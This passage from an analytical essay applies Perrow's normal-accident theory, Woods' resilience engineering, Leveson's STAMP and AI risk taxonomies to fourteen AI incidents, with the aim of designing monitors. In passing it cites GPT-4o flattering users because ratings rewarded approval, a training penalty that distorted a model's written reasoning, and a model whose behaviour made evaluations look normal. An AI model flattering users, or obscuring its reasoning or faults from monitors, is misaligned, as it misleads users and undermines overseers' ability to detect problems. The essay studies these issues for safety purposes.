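The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory of "normal accidents" in 1984. As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, accidents are a normal property of systems with high interactive complexity and tight coupling, because small failures in them can combine unexpectedly. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, and tight coupling means that one step follows another with little time or slack to intervene.

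Of the fourteen cases, the blackout and the flash crash most clearly combine Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling. They are also the only two cases classed as cross-scale interactions. Claude's overlapping faults and GPT-4o's combined changes were complex but more loosely coupled, since each company had time to correct them. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox was tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow's theory adds little in the case of Google Flu Trends, where the errors lasted for years and anyone could check them.

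Perrow classified systems rather than events, so an operator can use his two properties to assess a system before anything goes wrong and add slack where it is needed, such as a delay before an agent's deletions take effect. The properties also help explain why an ordinary error can have serious consequences, which the five kinds do not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed a student. The error was ordinary, but it became serious because the detector was tightly coupled to the police response, with no person required to confirm the detection first.

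David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering, which studies how people and machines adapt to events that designers didn't plan for. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) recommends adapting before a system nears saturation, the point at which it has no capacity left to respond. For the blackout, this means monitoring the number of requests against the number that remote staff can answer, which is much the same monitoring that the cross-scale label suggests.

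Woods also describes a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, much as Claude's recovery from isolated mistakes made Anthropic's evaluations look normal. It also found that automation can compensate for a fault but leave the aircraft in an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. None of the five kinds of surprise covers this masking, although it affects what monitors can detect.

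Woods revives a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world their model represents when the actual world is different. That description applies to the robotaxi in the smoke, the Waymo cars in freeway closures and Google Flu Trends. It covers cases that fit the five kinds badly, but an operator can't learn from it which mismatch to look for.

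Nancy Leveson's STAMP model, another approach from safety engineering, may be the strongest rival for choosing monitors. It treats safety as a control problem. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, accidents happen when safety constraints are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. OpenAI had the wrong feedback on GPT-4o because ratings measured approval, not honesty. Google's training penalty distorted the feedback from the model's written reasoning. An operator can ask in advance what feedback is missing, and the answer leads directly to something to measure. But an investigator can find some missing feedback after almost any accident, so STAMP's good fit with past cases is weak evidence for it.

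Taxonomies made for AI cover far more incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks, sorts causes by whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. All twenty unselected incidents would fit these categories, including the fake images and scams. But about nine of the fourteen chosen cases could be classified as unintentional acts of an AI system after deployment, although they need very different monitors. GMF is more specific about technical causes within a system, but it would help less with the blackout, in which the individual cars were following their rules.

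Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, come closest to the ecologists' approach. They treat AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, which are prone to feedback loops, cascades and rare but very damaging events. They also compare a model's sudden new abilities to water freezing, but many apparent jumps in ability are a result of strict scoring.

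Kolt and colleagues mainly argue that regulators should act early when a harm can spread through connected systems, because delay multiplies the damage while the losses from acting early often only add up. Suppose a fault starts in 10 systems and the number affected doubles each day. A regulator who waits five days for better evidence faces 320 faulty systems. Critics object that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that early action makes sense where risks can spread quickly, and that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

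Few of the fourteen cases spread in this way. The flash crash did, and the blackout did to some extent. In most of the others, the harm grew with the number of people using a faulty system and largely stopped when the company fixed or withdrew the system. The argument for very early intervention therefore rests more on what connected AI agents might do in future than on these incidents.

Kolt and colleagues also prefer flexible standards to rules that specify exactly what information should trigger action, because nobody can list every contingency. This conflicts with the advice to set limits on slow variables in advance, but less than it seems to, because a law has to work for years across systems that don't exist yet, while an operator sets limits for one system and can change them with the next version.
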